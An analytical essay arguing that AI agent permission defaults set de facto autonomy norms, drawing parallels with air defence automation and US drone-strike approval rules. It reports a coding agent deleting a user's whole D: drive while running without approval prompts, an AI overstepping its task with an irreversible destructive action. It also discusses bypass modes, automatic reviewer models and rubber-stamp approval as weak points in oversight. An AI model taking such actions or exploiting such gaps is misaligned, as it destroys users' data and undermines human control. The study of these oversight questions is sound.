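# How routine deployment choices set de facto norms for AI agent autonomy

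## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, toward a goal someone has given it. Many agents now work on people's own computers and accounts, where they can edit documents, install software and delete things. The companies that develop agents decide when an agent must stop and ask the user for approval. They build that decision into the product's settings and can change it with a software update.

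The claim is that these settings, together with the way companies handle incidents, set an accepted level of autonomy for AI agents before any formal rule does. Because the claim is about the order of events, dates and documents can be evidence against it.

### One folder, several settings

In November 2025 a photographer and graphic designer from Greece was using Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to build a program that would sort his pictures by rating. According to the AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* entry, when the agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, it ran the Windows command for removing a directory with the entire D: drive as the target. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) adds that the deletion skipped the Recycle Bin, and that the user had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs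 commands without user input. He had copies of most of the files on another drive. In a mode that required his approval, he would have seen the command before it ran, but he might not have spotted the mistake, since he was not a developer and knew only a little code.

Whether a coding agent asks before deleting a folder depends on its permission mode, the setting that decides which actions it can take without asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code can only read without asking. Before deleting a folder, it shows the user the command and waits for approval. This request for approval of a single action is called a permission prompt.

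A user's answer to a permission prompt can approve more than one action. In Anthropic's sample prompt for a command that runs a project's tests, one possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin the same way. Choosing it saves an allow rule, an instruction that lets a class of actions run without further prompts. For a shell command, the rule applies in every later session in that code repository. So if a user has an allow rule for `rm`, the Unix deletion command, Claude Code can delete an ordinary project folder without asking, even in Manual mode. Claude Code enforces these rules in software, so telling the model to be careful affects what it attempts but doesn't change its permissions.

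Auto mode is Anthropic's version of automatic review, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Here, whether the folder can be deleted depends on what is in it. By default, Anthropic has the reviewer block actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session began. The reviewer also blocks a forced deletion if it cannot work out the target from the conversation. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to prompting the user.

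Bypass mode turns prompts off and puts no other check in their place, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. Antigravity's Turbo mode, as The Register describes it, worked this way. Claude Code's version keeps a few exceptions, among them a prompt when the target is something like the user's home directory, though a further setting turns that prompt off too. Anthropic tells users to run the mode only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. Developers informally call it "yolo mode", a name that appears in GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

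Most of this matters only to people who open the settings. For everyone else the default decides, meaning the permission mode that applies when the user has chosen none. Defaults differ among the large products:

- In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, the built-in default is manual approval, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* names `rm` and its Windows cousin `del` among the commands that need it. An agent working in a separate copy of the project, however, always runs with everything allowed.
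- OpenAI's Codex, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes its standard preset, edits files and runs commands inside the project without asking. It asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. A sandbox, which is a limit that the operating system enforces on what a command can reach, backs this up.
- Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, after a change of default in 2026. Its configuration files still call Manual mode `default`, a leftover from the earlier arrangement.

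On a fresh installation, an agent about to delete a folder inside the project may ask the user first, proceed without asking, or refer the decision to a second model, depending on the product.

### Five levels of autonomy

Comparing these settings requires a common scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents by the role left to the user. Its running example is a research task about the economic impact of generative AI, but the folder example works just as well.

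| Level | The user's role | What happens to the folder | What control the user has |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the clean-up and picks the folder. The agent may suggest deleting it, and acts only on the user's word. | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide it. The user might keep the deletions and hand over the rest. | Editing the plan, or taking over the agent's part at any time |
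| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the clean-up, asks which old material still matters, and deletes accordingly. | Comments, pauses and requests for changes, perhaps with no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles on the folder by itself and asks for a yes or no. | Approval or refusal, and a list made in advance of what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent deletes the folder and records it in a log. | Reading the log, and an emergency off-switch |

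The step from consultant to approver is easy to miss because the agent asks the user something in both roles. A consultant is asked an open question, such as "What do you still need?", and shapes the answer, while an approver is asked to approve a finished decision. Most permission prompts put the user in the approver role.

Feng and colleagues' larger point is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. In their comparison, the model, tools, computer and user's request are the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a weak one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which grows with the tools an agent has. Taking away the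 delete command lowers an agent's agency, whereas requiring approval for each use of it lowers the agent's autonomy.

If this is right, somebody chooses how much an agent does unasked, and we can ask who chose and when. If autonomy simply rose with capability, there would be little for a norm to settle. The essay acknowledges that capability can influence autonomy, and its proposed method of measurement makes them harder to separate. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help and rate it at level 5 if it passed the tasks alone. That comes close to measuring what the agent can do, while the definition concerns what its maker lets it do. The definition is more useful for tracing norms, so an autonomy level here means how much an agent does without a person's approval, as set by design and settings, whatever the agent is capable of.

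In real products, how well a level-4 agent is restrained depends on how attentive its approver is. Feng and colleagues observe that if an agent needs only a simple approval to cause a risky result, its risk is similar to that of a level-5 agent, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems. The usual worry is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts.

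The other difficulty is automatic review, which has no obvious place on the scale. The essay allows a user to be an AI but defines the user as whoever made the original request. A model that Anthropic or OpenAI installs to check another model's commands made no request, so on a strict reading it is not the user. On that reading, automatic review moves the person most of the way from approver to observer and adds a check that the five levels do not describe.

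### Habit, norm and formal rule

If a programmer lets her agent delete folders without asking, and does so every day without thinking about it, she has a habit. If most programmers in her field do the same, it is a practice, a regular way of acting that a group shares, but it is still not a norm.

A norm is a shared understanding of what conduct is appropriate, so that departures from it need a justification. This follows a standard definition from international relations, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", which *What Isn't a Norm* (2019) quotes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. The same article criticizes scholars for now rarely saying what they mean by the word. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a stricter account. As *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains it, people follow norms because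 of empirical expectations about what others do and normative expectations about what others think one should do. A programmer who believes that everyone lets agents delete folders has an empirical expectation. She also has a normative one if she believes that her colleagues would think it odd or careless to do otherwise.

Formal rules are laws, regulations, treaties, official standards and official guidance. Some are binding and others are voluntary, which matters when someone says that "the rules" require human oversight. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in their encyclopedia entry on norms, note that formal laws sometimes express norms, such as which side of the road to drive on, but that a norm can influence behaviour without being codified. An employer's policy is not a formal rule in this sense. Since June 2026, for example, administrators of companies that use GitHub's coding agent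 have been able to switch off bypass mode for their staff, but that decision binds only those staff.

A de facto norm arises from practice, without an authority laying it down. Product defaults fit this idea slightly awkwardly because companies plan them, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* holds that the norms worth studying emerge from people's interactions without planning or design. But a company plans only its own product's behaviour. It does not decide whether rivals copy the setting, users come to see it as reasonable, or officials later write it down. Any norm would have to form through those responses, by the kind of process that theories drawn from air defence systems try to explain.

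### Three tests

For the claim to hold, the evidence has to pass three tests.

A de facto norm exists only if what agents do without approval is consistent across products and users. Similar menus of approval settings are weak evidence of this, because a product can offer manual approval, automatic review and bypass while nearly all its users have the same one turned on. Better evidence would be defaults that converge across companies, and figures on how many people keep them. A setting found in only one product is a company's policy rather than a norm, however popular the product.

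Warnings and blame are evidence of whether people treat a practice as appropriate, so that departures from it need a reason. Claude Code's bypass flag has the word "dangerously" in its name, and the first interactive session with the mode enabled opens with a dialog in which the user must accept responsibility. Anthropic thereby treats running without checks as the choice that needs a reason. After the Antigravity deletion, commenters on Reddit faulted the photographer for using Turbo mode. He accepted responsibility, but argued that he shared it with the maker of a tool that had no guardrails against an obviously dangerous command. Both sides were appealing to some standard, even if they disagreed about what it was. One Reddit dispute is very weak evidence of a norm. A stronger sign of a shift would be programmers having to explain why they insist on approving every deletion.

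The test is whether the conduct came before a formal rule and shaped it. Showing that the conduct came first is easier but not enough, because many practices that precede a law have no effect on it. Evidence of influence would include a rule that borrows the products' own categories, drafters who cite existing practice as their reason, or a requirement that stops just where the common default already stood. A rule that goes against the defaults would be evidence against influence. Where no formal rule on the point exists yet, the test can't be settled, though a norm might still have formed.

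### Three rival explanations

Evidence could pass the first two tests even if something other than the product default did most to set the norm.

Users may have loosened their settings before companies loosened the defaults. If many were already saving broad allow rules or turning on bypass mode, a company that later loosened its default was following its customers. Timing and usage figures can help show who led, but they won't fully settle the question, because users loosen settings through options that the maker designed. A prompt that offers "don't ask again", for example, makes it much easier to approve future actions in advance than to review each one.

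Safety evidence may have driven the change to automatic review. A company might find that tired users approve almost anything and that a reviewing model catches more of the harmful commands. The accepted level of autonomy would then follow from the data. If so, the company would probably have made the measurement before the change, and would tighten the setting if later results were bad. A justification that appears only after the change is weaker evidence that safety drove it.

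Existing law may already have set the limits on agent autonomy. Rules on liability, privacy and computer misuse predate AI agents, and a default may simply be one of the options they allow. If so, settings should be stricter where legal duties are heavier. Claude Code provides at least one example. For organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode when nothing else selects a mode. Users can still select auto mode or bypass mode, so the legal duty appears to have changed the default but not the available modes.

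## Air defence systems and the theory that practice makes norms, 1980s to 2026

Scholars of international relations disagree about where norms come from, and the long history of air defence bears on that disagreement. Since the 1980s, armed forces have used systems that can detect an aircraft or missile, classify it and shoot it down with little help from operators. Diplomats began meeting at the United Nations about autonomous weapons only in 2014. If thirty years of operation had already settled how much an operator needs to do, then a norm came before any formal rule, as is claimed for AI agents.

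### The norm life cycle

The older account starts with people who want a norm and argue for it openly. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) describes this as a life cycle with three stages. In the emergence stage, "norm entrepreneurs", usually backed by an organisation, try to persuade governments that some conduct is wrong or required. Once enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly in a cascade. These latecomers often face little pressure at home, but adopt the norm because they want other states to see them as legitimate and because holding out has become embarrassing. In the last stage, people internalize the norm, stop debating it and follow it more or less automatically.

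Finnemore and Sikkink observed that the tipping point rarely came before about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm. They added that some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. In the case of landmines, one of their examples, about 60 states backed a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. France and Britain produced mines, so their support mattered more than that of a country with none.

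Finnemore and Sikkink expected that most norms would need to be written into a treaty or an international organisation's rules before they could cascade, because writing a norm down makes clear what counts as a violation. A norm that spread for thirty years without anyone campaigning for it or writing it down would not fit their model well.

The campaign against autonomous weapons does fit the life cycle model. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that the civil society organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe the human involvement that a use of force should require. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and several governments then promoted the phrase at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Anyone following the model would watch those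 meetings and count the governments in favour.

### Norms that nobody argued for

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, object that models of this kind look for norms only where people are debating them. Engineers, trainers and crews also settle what is appropriate when they develop and test a weapon, train people for it and use it. By the time diplomats discuss the weapon, its operators may already have a well-established way of using it.

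Bode and Huelss also think that researchers have concentrated on fundamental norms, such as human rights or the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons, which concern what is morally or legally right. Procedural norms concern what is suitable within an organisation, such as efficiency or obedience to orders. The political scientist Antje Wiener had already included "standardized procedures" in a typology of norms, but she placed them below fundamental norms and assumed that they attract less ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can also shape fundamental ones. An army that promises to respect human rights still has to decide what its crews will check before they fire, and that decision determines much of what the promise means in practice. Few outsiders argue about such procedures, so an army can change them without attracting much attention.

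An arrangement adopted for speed might become the accepted one. Requiring a person to confirm each target slows a weapon down, and an enemy can interfere with the communication link that carries the confirmation. Armed forces therefore have a practical reason to move that person from "in the loop", where she controls each shot, to "on the loop", where she watches and can override. Bode and Huelss argue that such reasons can turn into standards. People get used to the efficient arrangement and come to regard it as the right one, and an officer who prefers the slower one then has to justify her preference.

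The 2018 article offers a research programme more than a finding. It documents weapons in development, such as a swarm of 103 small drones whose successful test the Pentagon announced in January 2017, but it does not trace how a particular crew's or army's sense of proper conduct changes. Bode and Huelss also concede that American drone strikes, their main precedent, fall well short of creating customary international law. They argue, more modestly and plausibly, that the strikes create a status quo that makes further use harder to challenge.

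Finnemore and Sikkink also considered practice, and named professional training as one of the ways people internalize a norm. But in their account, training passes on a standard that someone has already argued for, whereas Bode and Huelss think training can produce the standard.

In a 2023 article on human control over the use of force, Bode gave names to these two sources of norms. Public-deliberative normativity is the sense of what is appropriate that comes out of open debate, above all at the UN. Practice-based normativity comes out of designing weapons, training personnel for them and operating them. The two can interact, and for air defence the sequence would run roughly as follows:

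1. Missiles and aircraft get faster, so engineers give more of the work of detection, classification and firing to software. Armies train crews to supervise the software, and the smaller human role becomes ordinary.
2. Diplomats begin to debate how much human control a weapon needs. Their own forces already operate air defence systems, and they either cite these as acceptable or leave them out of the discussion.
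3. "Human control", the phrase under negotiation, takes on a meaning that the existing systems can satisfy.
4. The agreed wording goes back to defence ministries and manufacturers. If their current systems already comply, they have no reason to change the design or the training, and they can now point to an international text in support.

The sequence can fail at the second step. A delegation could object to how crews work now, and a campaign could press armies to disclose it. Public debate would then correct practice. The UN record offers some evidence of whether this has happened.

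### Twenty-eight systems and a smaller role for the operator

An air defence system protects a place such as a ship, a base or a city. Its radar detects an object, and software turns repeated detections into a track with a speed, height and heading. The system then sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly military aircraft should answer automatically. Software compares the track with stored profiles, classifies it and ranks it against other threats. In many systems the crew can choose between a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize the launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it. The operator's roles in these two modes resemble those of the approver and the observer on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy for AI agents.

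Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. At least 89 militaries use systems of this general type. Bode and Watts mainly found that, as armed forces delegated more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. They call the operator's remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". For most of a shift, the operator has little to do. Then, perhaps within a minute, she must work out whether the software has made a mistake, using information that comes mostly from the same software.

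Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. It has little significance at the moment of decision, because the system's speed, the complexity of its tasks and the demands on the operator leave no room for deliberation. It has also come to mean less over the decades, because each delegated task reduced what people decided for themselves.

Bode and Watts treat meaningful human control as a combination of technology, conditions of use, and the interaction between person and machine. Air defence systems seem to do well on conditions of use, because crews operate them within controlled settings and parameters. Bode and Watts think the interaction matters most. For it to work, they argue, an operator must understand how the system makes targeting decisions and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around her, and be able to question the machine's choice,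 which takes more than an abort button. They want international law to require all of this.

The catalogue is better evidence of how systems are designed than of how they are used, because it records features, and a system with an automatic mode may mostly run in another mode. For evidence about operators, the study examines failures involving four systems.

| Incident | System | Deaths | What went wrong with the human check |
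| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on the American cruiser USS Vincennes | 290 | Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, while the system's own data showed it climbing. |
| Two allied jets in the Iraq war, March and April 2003 | American Patriot batteries | 3 | Software classified the jets as missiles, and the crews had little means of finding out otherwise. |
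| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, July 2014 | Buk, fired from separatist-held eastern Ukraine | 298 | Little is public about what the crew saw. They apparently had a single launcher, without the separate radar vehicle that gives a fuller picture. |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020 | Iranian Tor-M1 | 176 | The crew had not realigned the launcher after moving it, and could not reach their command centre. |

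Because these cases are all disasters, they can show how supervision fails but not how often. They also don't all point to automation as the cause. On the Vincennes, the machine had the correct information and people misread it under stress, so one could cite that case as a reason to rely on the machine more. The Patriot cases support Bode and Watts's argument much better.

### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

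On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a track appeared on their screen, heading towards them and marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software had classified the track from the way the aircraft was flying. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and nobody had narrowed them to the threat Iraq posed. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

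Bode and Watts's conditions show how little the crew had to work with:

- **Understanding the system.** The crew needed to know that a friendly jet on its way home could match the profile of a missile. They were fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats, and not on spotting false alarms.
- **Understanding the situation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and did not have the full picture of the airspace.
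- **Questioning the machine.** IFF was their only independent check in the time available, and its silence seemed to confirm the software's mistake.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. Holding fire was the right decision, but everything on the screen suggested that it would get them killed. Humans were formally in control of the weapon, since the crew chose to fire, though they had no good grounds for choosing anything else.

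Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This training is the most useful evidence in the episode for a theory about practice, because training people to trust a machine amounts to teaching them what a good operator does. That is much closer to a norm than a list of features is. The board also recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

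In the Iranian case, delegation to software explains much less. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the misaligned launcher gave bearings more than 100 degrees off, so the crew misjudged the airliner's position and direction. The operator reported the target, but the message never reached the command centre. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. With a correct bearing or a working link, he might well have held fire regardless of how much the software did. The case supports a weaker conclusion than the Patriot one, which is that putting a person in charge adds little protection if they have seconds to act and can't check what they see.

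### Is regular conduct a norm?

Bode and Watts argue that operators have too little control, and also that decades of building and using these systems led to "the tacit acceptance of an unspoken norm" that a reduced human role in targeting is appropriate. The Tornado case alone can't establish the second claim.

A practice is not yet a norm. Crews may rely on automatic classification because missiles arrive fast, and regard this as a regrettable necessity. To identify customary law, an international lawyer would ask whether states believe the law requires or allows the practice. Bode and Huelss don't claim that much. Their standard is appropriateness, which is easier to meet than obligation but still requires some sign that the people involved approve. The army's training provides one, at least for the Patriot.

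Silence is harder to interpret. A diplomat who never mentions the Patriot in a debate on human control may think the system is acceptable. She may also think the debate concerns future weapons, or have instructions not to discuss how her country's air defences work. The record would look much the same whether everyone accepted an unspoken norm or simply preferred to avoid the subject.

The theory may also be impossible to refute. If an official endorses the reduced role, that counts as support for the norm, and if officials say nothing, the norm counts as tacit. Bode and Watts acknowledge that experts on human-machine interaction consider the operator's position deeply problematic, and that their criticism has led to some tactical changes in operating practice. They discount these changes because nobody reconsidered whether to keep adding autonomous features. Perhaps that is right, but the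 theory needs to specify what would count against it. Examples would be if armies gave up automatic modes after an accident and their allies did the same, or if states at the UN regularly criticized one another for leaving crews to supervise.

The best reply to the worry about silence is that officials have expressed a view. Bode and Watts report that participants in the debate on autonomous weapons do not regard air defence systems as problematic, because they assume that these systems operate under strict limits that amount to meaningful human control. This is a reasoned judgement, so it counts as evidence of approval in a way that conduct alone does not. But it shows acceptance of the systems more clearly than acceptance of the passive operator, since someone can approve of a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship without having any opinion on whether its operator has enough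 time.

American policy offers stronger evidence because it put the exception in writing. In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed as the first national policy on autonomous weapons, according to Bode and Huelss. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. It exempts systems that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or overwhelming attack while an operator supervises. American forces had been using automated air defences in roughly that way since the 1980s, so the formal rule exempted an existing practice and wrote the operator's supervisory role into the exemption. The Pentagon kept the exemption when it revised the directive in 2023.

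Even so, practice may not have caused the exemption. A saturation attack leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, which could explain both the practice and the rule. A developer of coding agents would have trouble using the same excuse, since a deletion command can usually wait for approval.

Public debate can also overturn an established practice, as it did with chemical weapons. Bode and Huelss themselves point out that states regulated and stigmatized these weapons only after armies had used them in war.

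### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to states a few days later (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The report characterizes autonomous weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires "control and human judgment" in their use, and covers risk reduction and accountability. It is not binding. During the final week, France and Portugal reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, transcript, 2026).

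The word "meaningful" is missing from that phrase. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, had referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At a later session, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording of the paragraph but accepted the new one, according to the United Nations transcript. Campaigners noticed the trend, and the programme from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a September side event whose title mentions "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

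In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiations on a treaty, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes the watered-down agreement that members reached, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding, and attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other big arms producers. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

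Finnemore and Sikkink's model explains this outcome fairly well. By Stop Killer Robots' own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, about half the world's states supported a treaty midway through the conference, well past the model's one-third mark. But the opponents are the kind of state that Finnemore and Sikkink considered critical, since a treaty without the main producers would not cover most of the weapons. The CCW also works by consensus, so each opponent has a veto.

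The September text probably covers existing air defences. Before the group adopted the characterization, in den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or primary function. According to the United Nations transcript, he also explained that a system falls within it if the system chooses its own targets from a category or class. An air defence battery that can engage anything it classifies as an incoming missile seems to meet that description, even if its crew usually keep it in a semi-automatic mode. The group had considered but did not adopt proposals to define these weapons by purpose, which might have let a state exclude its defensive systems. This is some evidence against the idea that diplomats simply accept existing systems without scrutiny.

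The requirement of control is much weaker. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person has authorized beforehand. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. A state that holds these views can keep operating its air defences as it does now.

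Delegates also removed passages that might have had more effect. Under the December 2025 draft, states should not make, acquire or stockpile autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They could keep a minimum number for training and countermeasures, but would have to destroy those when they were no longer needed. On 3 September, in den Bosch deleted what appears to be this paragraph, which Austria described as dealing with manufacturing. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

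Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists further cuts, which it attributes to pressure from states including Russia and the United States. The final text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft had required autonomous weapons to operate with those four qualities, and a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), treated them as part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating one. But if Bode is right that the operator's role takes shape in design and training, the cut to design matters a great deal. Under Türkiye and Russia's reading, the September text would not require any army to give a Patriot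 crew more than a minute, or a second source of information to check the screen against.

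## Armed drones: strikes first, written policy later, 2001 to 2026

Air defence crews have ceded decisions to software partly because missiles leave them so little time. A drone pilot, who flies the aircraft remotely and can watch a target for hours, usually has time to ask permission before firing. Since 2001, American presidents have changed who must give that permission and how certain they must be, much as a software company adjusts a permission mode. They put general rules in writing only after a decade of strikes.

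### From criticism to practice

Targeted killing is a state's premeditated killing of a person it has individually selected and does not hold in custody. Most states, including the United States, publicly condemned the practice until the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023). In July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly opposed Israel's killings of suspected Palestinian militants. In November 2002, the CIA used a Predator drone to kill six men travelling by car in Yemen. This was the first American drone strike away from a battlefield.

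The September attacks probably explain this reversal better than the drone does. Bode points out that the technology had existed for some time and the attacks removed some of the social constraints on using it. She also thinks the prospect of precise strikes at no risk to the pilot made the drone seem the appropriate tool for counterterrorism, so she does not treat politics and technology as separate causes.

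The CIA's campaign in Pakistan began in 2004 and grew slowly at first. The Los Angeles Times' *A look at U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan* (2015), which uses data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, shows one strike in 2004, five in 2007, 38 in 2008 and 128 in 2010, then a fall to 50 in 2012. Its yearly figures add up to 356 strikes before the year of the written policy. Dagia and Popalzai's *Explore the data* (2018) reports that the Bureau had recorded 430 strikes by February 2018, so more than four-fifths of those strikes came before the year of the policy.

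Other counts differ, but not by enough to change the sequence. Pakistani counterterrorism officials counted 409 strikes and 2,714 deaths between 2004 and 2018, according to Dawn (2018). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A picture of war* (2012) gives a range of 2,562 to 3,325 deaths by September 2012, including at least 474 civilians. Some of the strikes were "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked unidentified people because they behaved like militants. The totals therefore measure drone strikes and overstate targeted killing in the strict sense.

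The early strikes did follow procedures. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarizes a leaked classified study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and any one of them could stop a strike by objecting. Commanders also had to confirm through two independent kinds of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and project minimal civilian casualties.

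### Approval as a setting

On 22 May 2013 Barack Obama's administration adopted general rules, in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually known as the Presidential Policy Guidance. They covered operations outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", and approval had two stages:

1. An agency that wanted to carry out strikes proposed an operational plan, stating its objectives, legal basis, duration and aircraft. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed it, and the president decided.
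2. The agency then nominated a person by name. Its lawyers had to confirm that he was a lawful target, the National Counterterrorism Center assessed the case, and deputies from departments including State, Defense and Justice considered it. If their chiefs all agreed, the head of the agency could approve the killing after informing the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided.

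The person had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Before a strike, the agency needed near certainty that he was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. It also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed.

Later presidents changed these terms in both directions.

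| Rules in force | Who approves a strike on a named person | Who must pose the threat | Certainty about civilians |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 2013, Obama | The agency's head if senior officials are unanimous, otherwise the president | The person | Near certainty of no harm |
| 2017, Trump | An official at the level the approved plan sets, with some cases reserved for the president | The person's group, unless it is already in ongoing hostilities with the United States | Near certainty of no harm |
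| 2022, Biden | The president | The person | Near certainty of no harm |
| 2025, Trump | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The rules loosened most with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). An agency could now seek approval for "a persistent campaign of direct action", and its proposal had to state the expected tempo of operations and how far down the hierarchy approval would go. The agency no longer had to distinguish named high-value targets from other people. Such approval resembles an allow rule for a coding agent, since someone senior accepts a class of actions once and others decide the individual cases. In 2013 an agency had to send a first report within 48 hours of any strike, but the 2017 rules allowed 14 days from the end of an operation or a whole campaign.

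Joe Biden reversed much of this in October 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required the president to approve each named target. He also had to grant a variance for any strike on someone else or any strike that could not meet the criteria. On this point Biden's policy was stricter than Obama's, which had let agency heads approve uncontroversial cases, although a senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of Obama's.

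Biden's rules applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria, according to *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (Kokotakis, 2023). They left agencies free to defend American personnel and foreign partners under attack or imminent threat. The military's regional commands typically authorize such defensive strikes without asking the White House, so the effect of Biden's tighter rules depended partly on which strikes commanders classed as defensive.

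Donald Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his own 2017 rules. The following month his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and let them order strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers changes during 2025, says the 2017 rules have been the framework since they were restored.

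### Can a rule reverse a practice?

Each rewrite changed who could approve strikes, so a rule can quickly reverse that part of a practice. But none of the three texts ended the strikes, and each let the president authorize exceptions. The 2013 and 2017 rules also state that they create no rights anyone can enforce against the government. They are formal rules, since they are official guidance that binds the agencies, but they work more like a company's default setting than a statute because whoever is president can change them.

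It is also hard to credit the 2013 guidance with the decline in strikes in Pakistan, because they had already fallen by more than half between 2010 and 2012. They kept falling afterwards, to 13 in 2015 according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Monthly Updates on the Covert War* (2016), but strikes in Somalia rose from three to 11 that year.

The protection of civilians is better evidence that a written rule can lead practice. In 2011 and 2012, commanders in Yemen and Somalia had to project that civilian casualties would be minimal. The 2013 guidance set a standard of near certainty that there would be none, and both Trump and Biden kept that wording while changing much else. It is less clear whether crews met the standard. In December 2013, seven months after Obama adopted it, an American drone hit a wedding procession in Yemen and may have killed up to 12 civilians.

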